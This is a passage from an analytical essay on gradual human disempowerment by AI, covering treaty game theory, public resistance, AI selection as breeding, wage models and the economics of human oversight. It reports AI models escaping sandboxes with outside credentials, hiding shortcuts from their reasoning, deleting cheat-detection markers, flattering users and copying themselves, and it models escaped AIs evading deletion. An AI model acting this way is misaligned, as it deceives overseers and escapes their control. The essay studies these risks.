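where δ is the value of next year's gains relative to this year's, and *k* is the number of years before the other side finds out. With δ at 0.9, the agreement holds if each side can detect cheating within six years. With δ at 0.7, they have to detect it within one. But suppose a short lead let the cheat dominate its rival for good and keep gaining 5 a year. The rival could never punish it, and the agreement would fail however much both governments cared about the future.

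*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives reasons leaders might fail to cooperate. One is that hundreds of officials may have a say in a democracy. Two governments could each use AI to check whether the other was keeping its promises, but neither would trust the other's AI without inspecting its code and training data, which both would want to keep secret. In the discussion, a defender of the gradual disempowerment paper added that governments that want a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Another participant asked why leaders would listen to wise AI advisers when they so often appoint bad human ones.

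According to the critique, early action is less necessary against a gradual problem than against a coup, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and can use AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable only if people keep their leverage through the early stages.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, repeated in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that obedient AI would not save people from political marginalisation. But replacing officials with machines could also help voters, because human officials sometimes obstruct an elected government and obedient machines would not. However, machines loyal to the president personally would also obey a president who had lost an election. The outcome would depend on whose orders the state's AI systems followed when the president, the legislature and the courts disagreed,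 and on whether governments that no longer needed their citizens' taxes still accepted losing elections.

### Resistance and the missing feedback

People can resist without waiting for an election. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the main gradual scenarios leave out most of this resistance. It examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In that scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and make society less resilient, until they set off a chain of events ending in irreversible collapse.

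Jedlička accepts that these harms could reinforce one another, but objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, firms replace workers, the workers lose influence, and the firms can then replace more of them. But losing their jobs may also anger workers enough to organise, and their protests may lead to laws that slow the replacement. A scenario without this second kind of feedback will almost inevitably slide towards disaster. Jedlička attributes the omission to a form of technological determinism, in which technology drives events while people's attitudes stay roughly as they are.

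Jedlička describes several ways in which people could change the course of events, including through their beliefs. A public that blames AI for layoffs may turn against it even if the layoffs had another cause, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Beliefs matter most when people organise around them. He mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the rural rioters who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. They could face an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", including workers whose jobs depend on the AI industry.

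People's feelings about AI could also divide them. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, and suggests that people who grow attached to AI may defend it. Others may resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom. Countries will differ too. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

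He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in social and political life that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI. It could happen before such AI exists and might prevent its development. Predictions of disempowerment could then turn out false because they alarmed enough people.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, which they mostly expect automated security forces to contain. But he goes too far in claiming that they consider only harmful feedback, since they also discuss how voters can use the state to restrain firms. They also offer a mechanism, which is that institutions come to need people less. The dispute is over whether resistance would be strong enough to offset that falling need.

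Resistance to new technology had mixed results in the historical cases. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The rural rioters were more successful. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, threshing machines did not return on their old scale. Labour was so cheap in the affected counties that the machines saved farmers little, which made the machines easier to give up. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike of almost five months, when the studios still needed their scripts. These cases suggest that resistance works better when the machine's advantage is small or the protesters are hard to replace, and both conditions would become rarer as AI improved.

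Differences between countries could also work against people. If one country restricts AI and another does not, selection can favour one over the other. The country with restrictions might lose trade and military power to its rival, or it might avoid a disaster that ruins its rival and become a model for other countries.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that having survived earlier technologies does not guarantee that people will survive this one. He leaves the question of when resistance becomes decisive to future research. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the worry that present conditions may let dependence on AI develop faster and become harder to reverse. The most useful evidence would come from places where a backlash has already changed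 how firms or governments use AI, especially if the change lasted while competitors elsewhere carried on as before.

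## Are AI systems selected like wild organisms or bred like livestock?

Developers decide which models to train, sell and retire, so a public backlash against AI would have to work largely through them. Breeders have similar power over cattle, which have become tamer through breeding. If developers' choices matter more than anything the models do to survive, even fierce competition might produce obedient models, and Hendrycks would be wrong to expect selfish ones.

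The philosophers Boudry and Friederich defend this view in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Boudry restated it in May 2026 in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which the magazine Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so do dogs bred in a kennel. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

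They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A Darwinian space is like a graph in which each axis measures one way a process can resemble evolution in the wild. One axis might show how faithfully offspring copy their parents, and another how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical wild species sit near one corner. Empires sit further away, because strong ones grow but have no offspring in the usual sense. Most computer viruses also sit further away, because they multiply without mutating.

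AI systems are far from that corner too. Companies copy ideas from their competitors, so a model has no clear line of descent, and engineers often redesign a model all at once instead of making many small changes. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important axis. Evolution is less Darwinian the more somebody steers it, either by planning which variants appear or by choosing which ones survive. They think the choice of survivors matters more. A breeder who relies on chance mutations but keeps only the gentlest puppies will still get gentle dogs.

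Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers built it and decided to release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. Boudry and Friederich conclude that docile traits may win even in a ruthless market, as long as customers and regulators want them. They don't claim that domestication makes AI systems safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

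Their main evidence about markets comes from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter account of the paper, attributes this mostly to public fear of radiation and to regulation so strict that it made reactors slow and expensive to build. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that governments can override the market than that markets reward safety. Everyone can also recognise a plane crash or a meltdown, whereas a gradual loss of human influence has no equivalent event.

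Boudry and Friederich would worry if AI systems "went feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed by themselves. To do so, AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing power and money over many generations. In that case, they agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, which would make the process less Darwinian but the results no better for people.

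### What breeders can see, and what sells

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they think even breeding could go wrong. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which doesn't help a cow escape, whereas developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which might help a system deceive people or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that animals became easier to control over thousands of years of breeding, but AI systems may become harder.

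Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to the view that ability by itself brings a wish to escape. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because a chess program only picks moves, while an agent's job may include handling passwords, running other programs and persuading people. Some of the skills that make an agent useful are ones it would also need to get around its supervisors.

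Breeders can also select only on traits they can observe. Müller and colleagues point out that developers can test only how a complex AI system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times daily.

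In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that selecting on outward behaviour carries some risk, but notes that all breeders worked this way until recently. They produced good dogs without knowing anything about genes, though breeding also had effects they didn't expect. *Are AIs Like Animals?* gives the example of silver foxes bred only for friendliness, which also became better at some mental tasks. It also mentions the Lumper, a potato that much of Ireland's poor lived on because it gave large crops on bad soil. Nobody could see that it had no resistance to blight until the disease reached Europe in 1845. About a million people died in the famine that followed.

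Breeders also face selection, because kennels close if nobody wants their dogs. Müller and colleagues argue that even if AI companies select for docility, other people will select for different things later in a model's life. Social media platforms may prefer models that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer models that evade filters. Where developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify it. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred for different purposes, and that such variety makes one selfish type less likely to take over everywhere. He accepts that some of these models may do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributes the harm to the people who profit from it rather than to blind evolution.

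That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it concedes a good deal, since things that people design can still harm people, as cigarettes did. The same is true of animals that people breed. Within the past few decades, breeders created the American Bully XL, a large and powerful dog that became popular with buyers in Britain. People controlled its reproduction throughout, but after a series of fatal attacks the government banned its sale and breeding in England and Wales at the end of 2023. It took a law to protect bystanders because neither breeders nor buyers had enough reason to stop.

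### When breeding for docility works

Animal breeders use formulas for selecting on several traits at once, and a simplified one shows what this dispute depends on. Suppose developers keep the models that score highest on

usefulness + *w* × apparent docility

where *w* is the weight they give to docility. Let *t* be the strength of the trade-off between usefulness and real docility, with 0 meaning no trade-off. Let *r* be the correlation between apparent and real docility, which is 1 if tests are perfect and 0 if they reveal nothing. If all these traits vary equally and new models fully inherit them, real docility increases from one generation to the next only if

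*w* × *r* > *t*

Suppose developers care half as much about docility as about usefulness, so *w* is 0.5, and the trade-off *t* is 0.3. With perfect tests, models become more docile. If the correlation between apparent and real docility is only 0.5, the left side falls to 0.25, below *t*, and models become less docile, although they may look more docile in every test.

For Boudry's chess programs, *t* is close to zero, so almost any preference for docility is enough. For airlines, *w* is large because passengers and regulators care so much about crashes. Müller and colleagues expect *t* to grow with intelligence and *r* to fall as systems become more complex. A company could choose a higher *w* to compensate, but competition limits how high it can go. A regulator could raise *w* for every company at once, but would have to rely on the same imperfect tests.

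### What selection has produced so far

Developers can breed restraint into AI systems when they look for it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its new model less likely to leave a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. According to the news site Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model was also better at finding security flaws, so in this case greater ability did not come with less restraint. But statements of suspicion about being tested were more common from Mythos 5.2 than from other recent Claude models, which makes it harder to infer how it behaves elsewhere.

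A Google training run shows how selection on appearances can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the run accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model learned to mention shortcuts less, but not to take fewer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Language about shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The run was small and not part of any released model, and Google uses it to explain why it avoids such penalties. Developers who notice a mistake of this kind can correct it, as a breeder can.

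The result weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They say that an AI system would hide its selfishness from developers only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Boudry adds that a language model in use gains nothing from misleading people, because its future does not depend on doing so. However, selection can favour misleading behaviour that impresses the evaluators, even without any prior motive, as Harris's model also implies.

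The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer than most AI research to breeding a population of agents. The program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests it and adds it to the archive if it works. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from pretending to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. Boudry rightly objects to calling this an ecosystem, since people set the tests that decided which agents had offspring. It is a breeding programme and, as is typical of those, it can favour a high score on the test over the trait the breeders wanted.

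*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers evidence about markets. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. They told the models to stay truthful. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

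Training on audience preferences made harmful content more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest relative increase was for Qwen, one of the two models, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent with the second method. But the same training reduced the share for the other model, Llama, from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

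El and Zou call the pattern a bargain, in which models succeed by becoming less honest, but their sales figures suggest that most of the gain in sales did not come from dishonesty. Real people who compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. Yet the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product had risen only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, far too little to explain the preference. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but its sales hardly improved. The false claims look more like a side effect of selecting for something else, as the foxes' mental abilities were. That is moderately good news, because a company could probably remove the false claims without losing many sales.

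Flattery is harder to remove, because customers like it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users for almost anything. Trial users had liked it, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When it replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained that they missed the model's warmth, and the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' affection kept the model in service about six months longer than OpenAI had planned, but the company still made the final decision.

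Boudry thinks the overall trend shows that domestication is working. Companies retrain models that misbehave, and newer models do better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He may well be right about the trend, but the tests measure apparent docility, so they cannot show by themselves that real docility has increased as much.

### From escape to evolution

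AI systems have taken some of the steps they would need to go feral. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another from 2026 in which language models copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. A reader of Boudry's essay brought up an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is evolution yet. For that, the copies would also have to differ in ways that affect their survival, and pass those differences on.

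Software can evolve by natural selection in a closed environment. Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, let small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time with nobody choosing among them. As Boudry describes, it produced parasites, parasites that lived on other parasites, and arms races between them, all within the simulation.

If AI systems evolved in the open, trying to delete them could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose each escaped AI makes eight copies of itself, and defenders delete 90 per cent of the copies before they can copy themselves again. On average 0.8 copies survive, so the population shrinks. Now suppose there are 1,000 of these AIs and one variant that is better at hiding, so that defenders delete only 80 per cent of its copies and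 1.6 survive on average. After ten generations there will be about 107 ordinary AIs and 110 of the variant. The total will have fallen by nearly four-fifths, but from then on it will grow.

The variant can arise only if copies come to differ, however. Exact copies of one model would all be equally easy to catch, and defenders could wipe them out. The danger is much greater once escaped systems can rewrite themselves or retrain their copies. Escaped systems would also start out domesticated. Another of Boudry's readers remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited traits people had selected. Selection would take time to undo such traits, though perhaps not much if generations lasted hours.

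Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that a parasite usually dies without hosts. But as in Lo and Zhao's model, this would restrain only AI systems that still needed people.

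The two sides agree more on policy than on the forecast. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete and centralised human control, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the existing checks on AI systems to tell whether such controls are working. It would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's own abilities.

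The most direct test would be to find out why the AI systems in use at any time are still running. If developers can withdraw a model and it disappears, as GPT-4o did from ChatGPT, people are still choosing which models survive. If copies keep running after everyone responsible has tried to delete them, and the versions that are hardest to delete become more common, Hendrycks's comparison with wild organisms will fit better. Models with published weights are in between. Nobody can recall them, but so far they spread mainly because people choose to download and run them. An obedient model that companies keep because it replaces expensive staff would also count as domesticated.

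## Does it pay to remove human labour and human oversight?

An AI model that always obeys can still put people out of work if companies keep it because it costs less than staff. Companies gain from replacing people only if the machines are still cheaper once the cost of their mistakes is included. Workers have to produce something worth more than their wages, but the calculation is different for reviewers, whose pay has to be less than the losses they prevent.

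### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as that party's lead is bigger in some tasks than in others. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 100 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. The AI is 20 times as fast with contracts but only 10 times as fast with letters. A person who spends an hour on letters saves the AI six minutes, enough to draft two more contracts, whereas the person could have drafted only one in that hour. So there is still a reason to hire the person to answer letters.

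The principle does not determine the person's wage. Nobody will pay more for those ten letters than six minutes of AI time would cost. If AI time costs $5 an hour, the wage cannot stay above $0.50 an hour. A person whose food and housing cost $3 for every hour worked could find work at that wage but could not live on it. Even finding work is uncertain in practice, because an employer will not hire the person if recruiting and managing them costs more than $0.50 an hour.

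The ceiling on wages is much higher if computing power is scarce. If other users would pay $500 for an hour of AI time, the same ten letters are worth up to $50, even though the AI is no more capable. Wages therefore depend on how fast people build chips and power stations, as well as on what AI can do.

### Wages when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo works out where this leads, assuming that AI becomes able to do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which could stay at its present level without limiting growth. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

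Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not reserve any bottleneck work for people. Suppose that only people maintained power lines. The number of people is fixed while computing power keeps growing, so a shortage of maintenance would soon hold up everything else, and it would pay to move some machines into maintenance. The same happens with every other bottleneck. People may keep working beside the machines, but they earn only the value of the computing power they save. Those in supplementary work earn less than that, because otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs too.

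Total income grows with computing power and the human contribution does not, so the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo's upper limit for that share is the computing power needed to replace all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all existing computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers about 10^21, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On these figures, eight billion people still have far more computing power than the machines. If total computing power doubled every year, the limit would drop to 10 per cent after about 19 to 26 years. It could drop much sooner, because AI already does many office tasks with far less computation than a brain uses.

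Yet Restrepo also finds that total wages end up no lower than before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. This is a pure case of relative disempowerment, since workers as a group earn at least as much as before while their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. The result covers total wages, so particular workers can still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

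### Wages on the way there

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is more pessimistic about wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh treat all work as small tasks of varying complexity, and assume that machines master increasingly complex tasks at a pace set outside the model. The tasks depend on each other, as cooking and washing-up do in a restaurant.

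A small version of their model, with invented quantities, shows what happens. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let *K* be the capacity of all machines relative to the whole workforce. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), the wage is

(1 − *a*)² / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²)²

until *a* reaches *K*/(*K* + 1), and 1 from then on. A wage of 1 is what a worker would produce with no machines at all.

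| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if machines have 4 times the workforce's capacity | Wage if they have 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation at first raises wages, because machines make most things abundant and the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. As machines take over more tasks, workers compete for the few that remain, and wages fall. Building more machines delays this fall, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, however, building more of them can't prevent wages from falling.

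The table also explains most of the apparent conflict with Restrepo. Wages at full automation are no lower than they were with no machines, but they are far below what workers earned halfway to full automation. Restrepo makes the first comparison, because his economy starts without any computing power. People today already work with a great deal of machinery, so a promise that wages will not fall below what they could earn without it offers them little reassurance.

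Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain, wages keep rising forever at about the pace of the past century. If full automation arrives within 20 years, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. If it arrives within five years, the collapse starts in year three, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the scenarios. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there are enough new machines to make workers scarce again.

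The main question is therefore whether some valuable tasks will stay out of machines' reach, perhaps because societies choose to reserve them for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, could keep wages growing. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it lacked the human touch.

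We can't tell from either model whether people would be poor. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single typical household supplies the labour and owns the machines, so its income from capital booms when wages collapse, but most real households own little capital.

### Employment so far

The best evidence on whether employers are already replacing people concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.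 Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier.

Older workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. The losses come mostly from reduced hiring, and they are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Pay has hardly changed. This fits poorly with the wage models, in which wages fall until everybody has work. An employer who finds a junior too expensive usually decides not to open the position rather than offer half the salary.

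Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they compare jobs that need similar education, it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or allow for remote work.

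France shows a similar pattern. In October 2026 the Banque de France, the central bank, published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A firm that hires fewer people and loses fewer can stay the same size while its staff grow older. This would fit the idea that automation begins with people who have not yet been hired and so cannot strike.

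AI may not be the cause of every such decline. Youth hiring has also fallen in Canada, but a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was responsible, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Employers' plans are mixed. The European Central Bank (ECB) studied about 5,300 euro-area firms and found that those planning to invest in AI planned to hire more people than those that were not. Genre and Parpais report on an early-2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly, so the gains may at first go more to owners than to customers.

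Company announcements are less reliable. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites this as a sign of where firms are heading. However, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they want for other reasons. It adds that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

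The argument from selection depends on firms doing better because they hired fewer juniors, but none of these studies measures whether they did. A firm may have cut too deeply and find in five years that it has no experienced staff to promote. The studies also track employment rather than how much workers still decide.

### When a reviewer is worth the money

Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 tasks a day and each error costs the firm $200. A reviewer costs $600 a day and catches half the errors. If the agent gets 1 per cent of tasks wrong, it makes ten errors a day. The reviewer catches five of them and saves $1,000, so review pays. If the error rate falls to 0.4 per cent, the reviewer catches two errors and saves $400, and the firm would do better without review. In general review pays if

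tasks × error rate × share caught × cost per error > cost of the reviewer

Here the break-even error rate is 0.6 per cent. Better AI therefore undermines the case for oversight even if nobody dislikes oversight.

If the courts hold the firm liable for more of the damage, so that each error costs it $500, the reviewer saves $1,000 at an error rate of 0.4 per cent and is worth hiring again. But this only lowers the break-even error rate to 0.24 per cent. If the agent improves beyond that, the firm will drop review unless the penalties rise too.

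The $500 might have been the true cost all along, with $200 falling on the firm and $300 on outsiders, such as a customer's customers. Without liability, the firm ignores the $300 and drops a reviewer who is worth $1,000 a day to society. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. Suppose one task in a million causes $10 million of damage. A reviewer who catches half of these disasters prevents an average of $5,000 of damage a day. But a firm with only $1 million to lose saves just $500 a day, less than the reviewer costs. Without the reviewer, it would also run for nearly three years, on average, before its first disaster, and might conclude that there was no danger.

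The share of errors caught also tends to fall as errors become rarer, because people are less attentive when there is little to find. Bastani and Cachon (2025), cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving human overseers enough incentive to do the job properly becomes prohibitively expensive. If the reviewer's catch rate drops from half to a fifth, review at an error rate of 0.4 per cent saves only $400 and no longer pays for itself, even when each error costs $500.

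AI can also take over the reviewer's job. Suppose a second AI system checks the work first, for a few dollars a day, and catches half the errors. At the original 1 per cent error rate and $200 per error, the human reviewer now finds half of the remaining five errors and saves $500. If the reviewer costs more than that, the firm saves money by leaving the checking to the second system. Human review would still be worth the money if people were especially good at spotting errors that machines miss, which is plausible when the two AI systems share the same training and so miss the same errors.

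Delay also costs money. If waiting for review loses the firm $500 a day in sales, a reviewer who costs $600 a day has to save $1,100 a day to break even. Delay seems to have been the main consideration for the OpenAI team whose engineers stopped reading most of their agents' code.

### Do people improve on AI alone?

A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling an AI that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. In another, identifying birds, people alone were more accurate than AI alone, at 81 per cent against 73, and people with AI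 reached 90 per cent.

Combinations of people and AI tended to follow the same pattern, gaining where people were better than the AI to begin with and losing where the AI was better, probably because people could not tell when to trust it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a similar result from a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

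These results count against the hope that firms will keep people involved because doing so always produces better decisions. They are weaker evidence against oversight itself, because the experiments measured average accuracy on short tasks, often with AI systems that are now long out of date. An overseer who is useless on a typical day may still be worth having for the rare occasion when someone has to stop the system. This benefit is hard to test in an experiment or to see in a firm's accounts.

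### Oversight in practice

Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that handing over the writing of code is much easier than handing over all the decisions about it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The news site Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures are not comparable, since a person can contribute to work that an AI leads.

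Outside the AI companies, people are moving into supervision. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied more than 20 companies across four industry groups. Where these companies applied AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills required. The move to supervision fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that human work will shift towards control. We cannot tell from the findings how often the supervisors intervene, or whether the companies would lose anything if they stopped.

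Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that constant approval requests make people pay less attention to each one, so this may well be better oversight. It could also turn into no oversight if users run dozens of agents and stop watching most of them.

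### The race between firms

Competition can make a firm automate even when all the firms would be better off if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein see between people and AIs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build a model of this in which the harm comes from lost customers. Workers spend part of their wages on what the firms sell. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces every firm's sales. Let *s* be the saving per task, *N* the number of firms and ℓ the spending lost, where

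ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the share of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits. Each firm's share of the loss is only ℓ/*N*, so it gains by automating if *s* > ℓ/*N*, but the firms as a group gain only if *s* > ℓ.

Suppose four firms each pay a wage of $100 for a task that AI can do for $70, so *s* is $30. If λ is 0.8 and η is 0.4, then ℓ is $48, and each firm bears $12 of it. For each task the firms could automate, one firm's profit changes as follows.

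| | The other three keep their workers | The other three automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$36 |
| This firm automates | +$18 | −$18 |

A firm is $18 better off automating in both columns, so every firm automates, and each ends up $18 worse off than if none had. This happens even if the managers foresee it. More competitors make the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss its automation causes, while a monopolist would bear all of it and therefore hold back.

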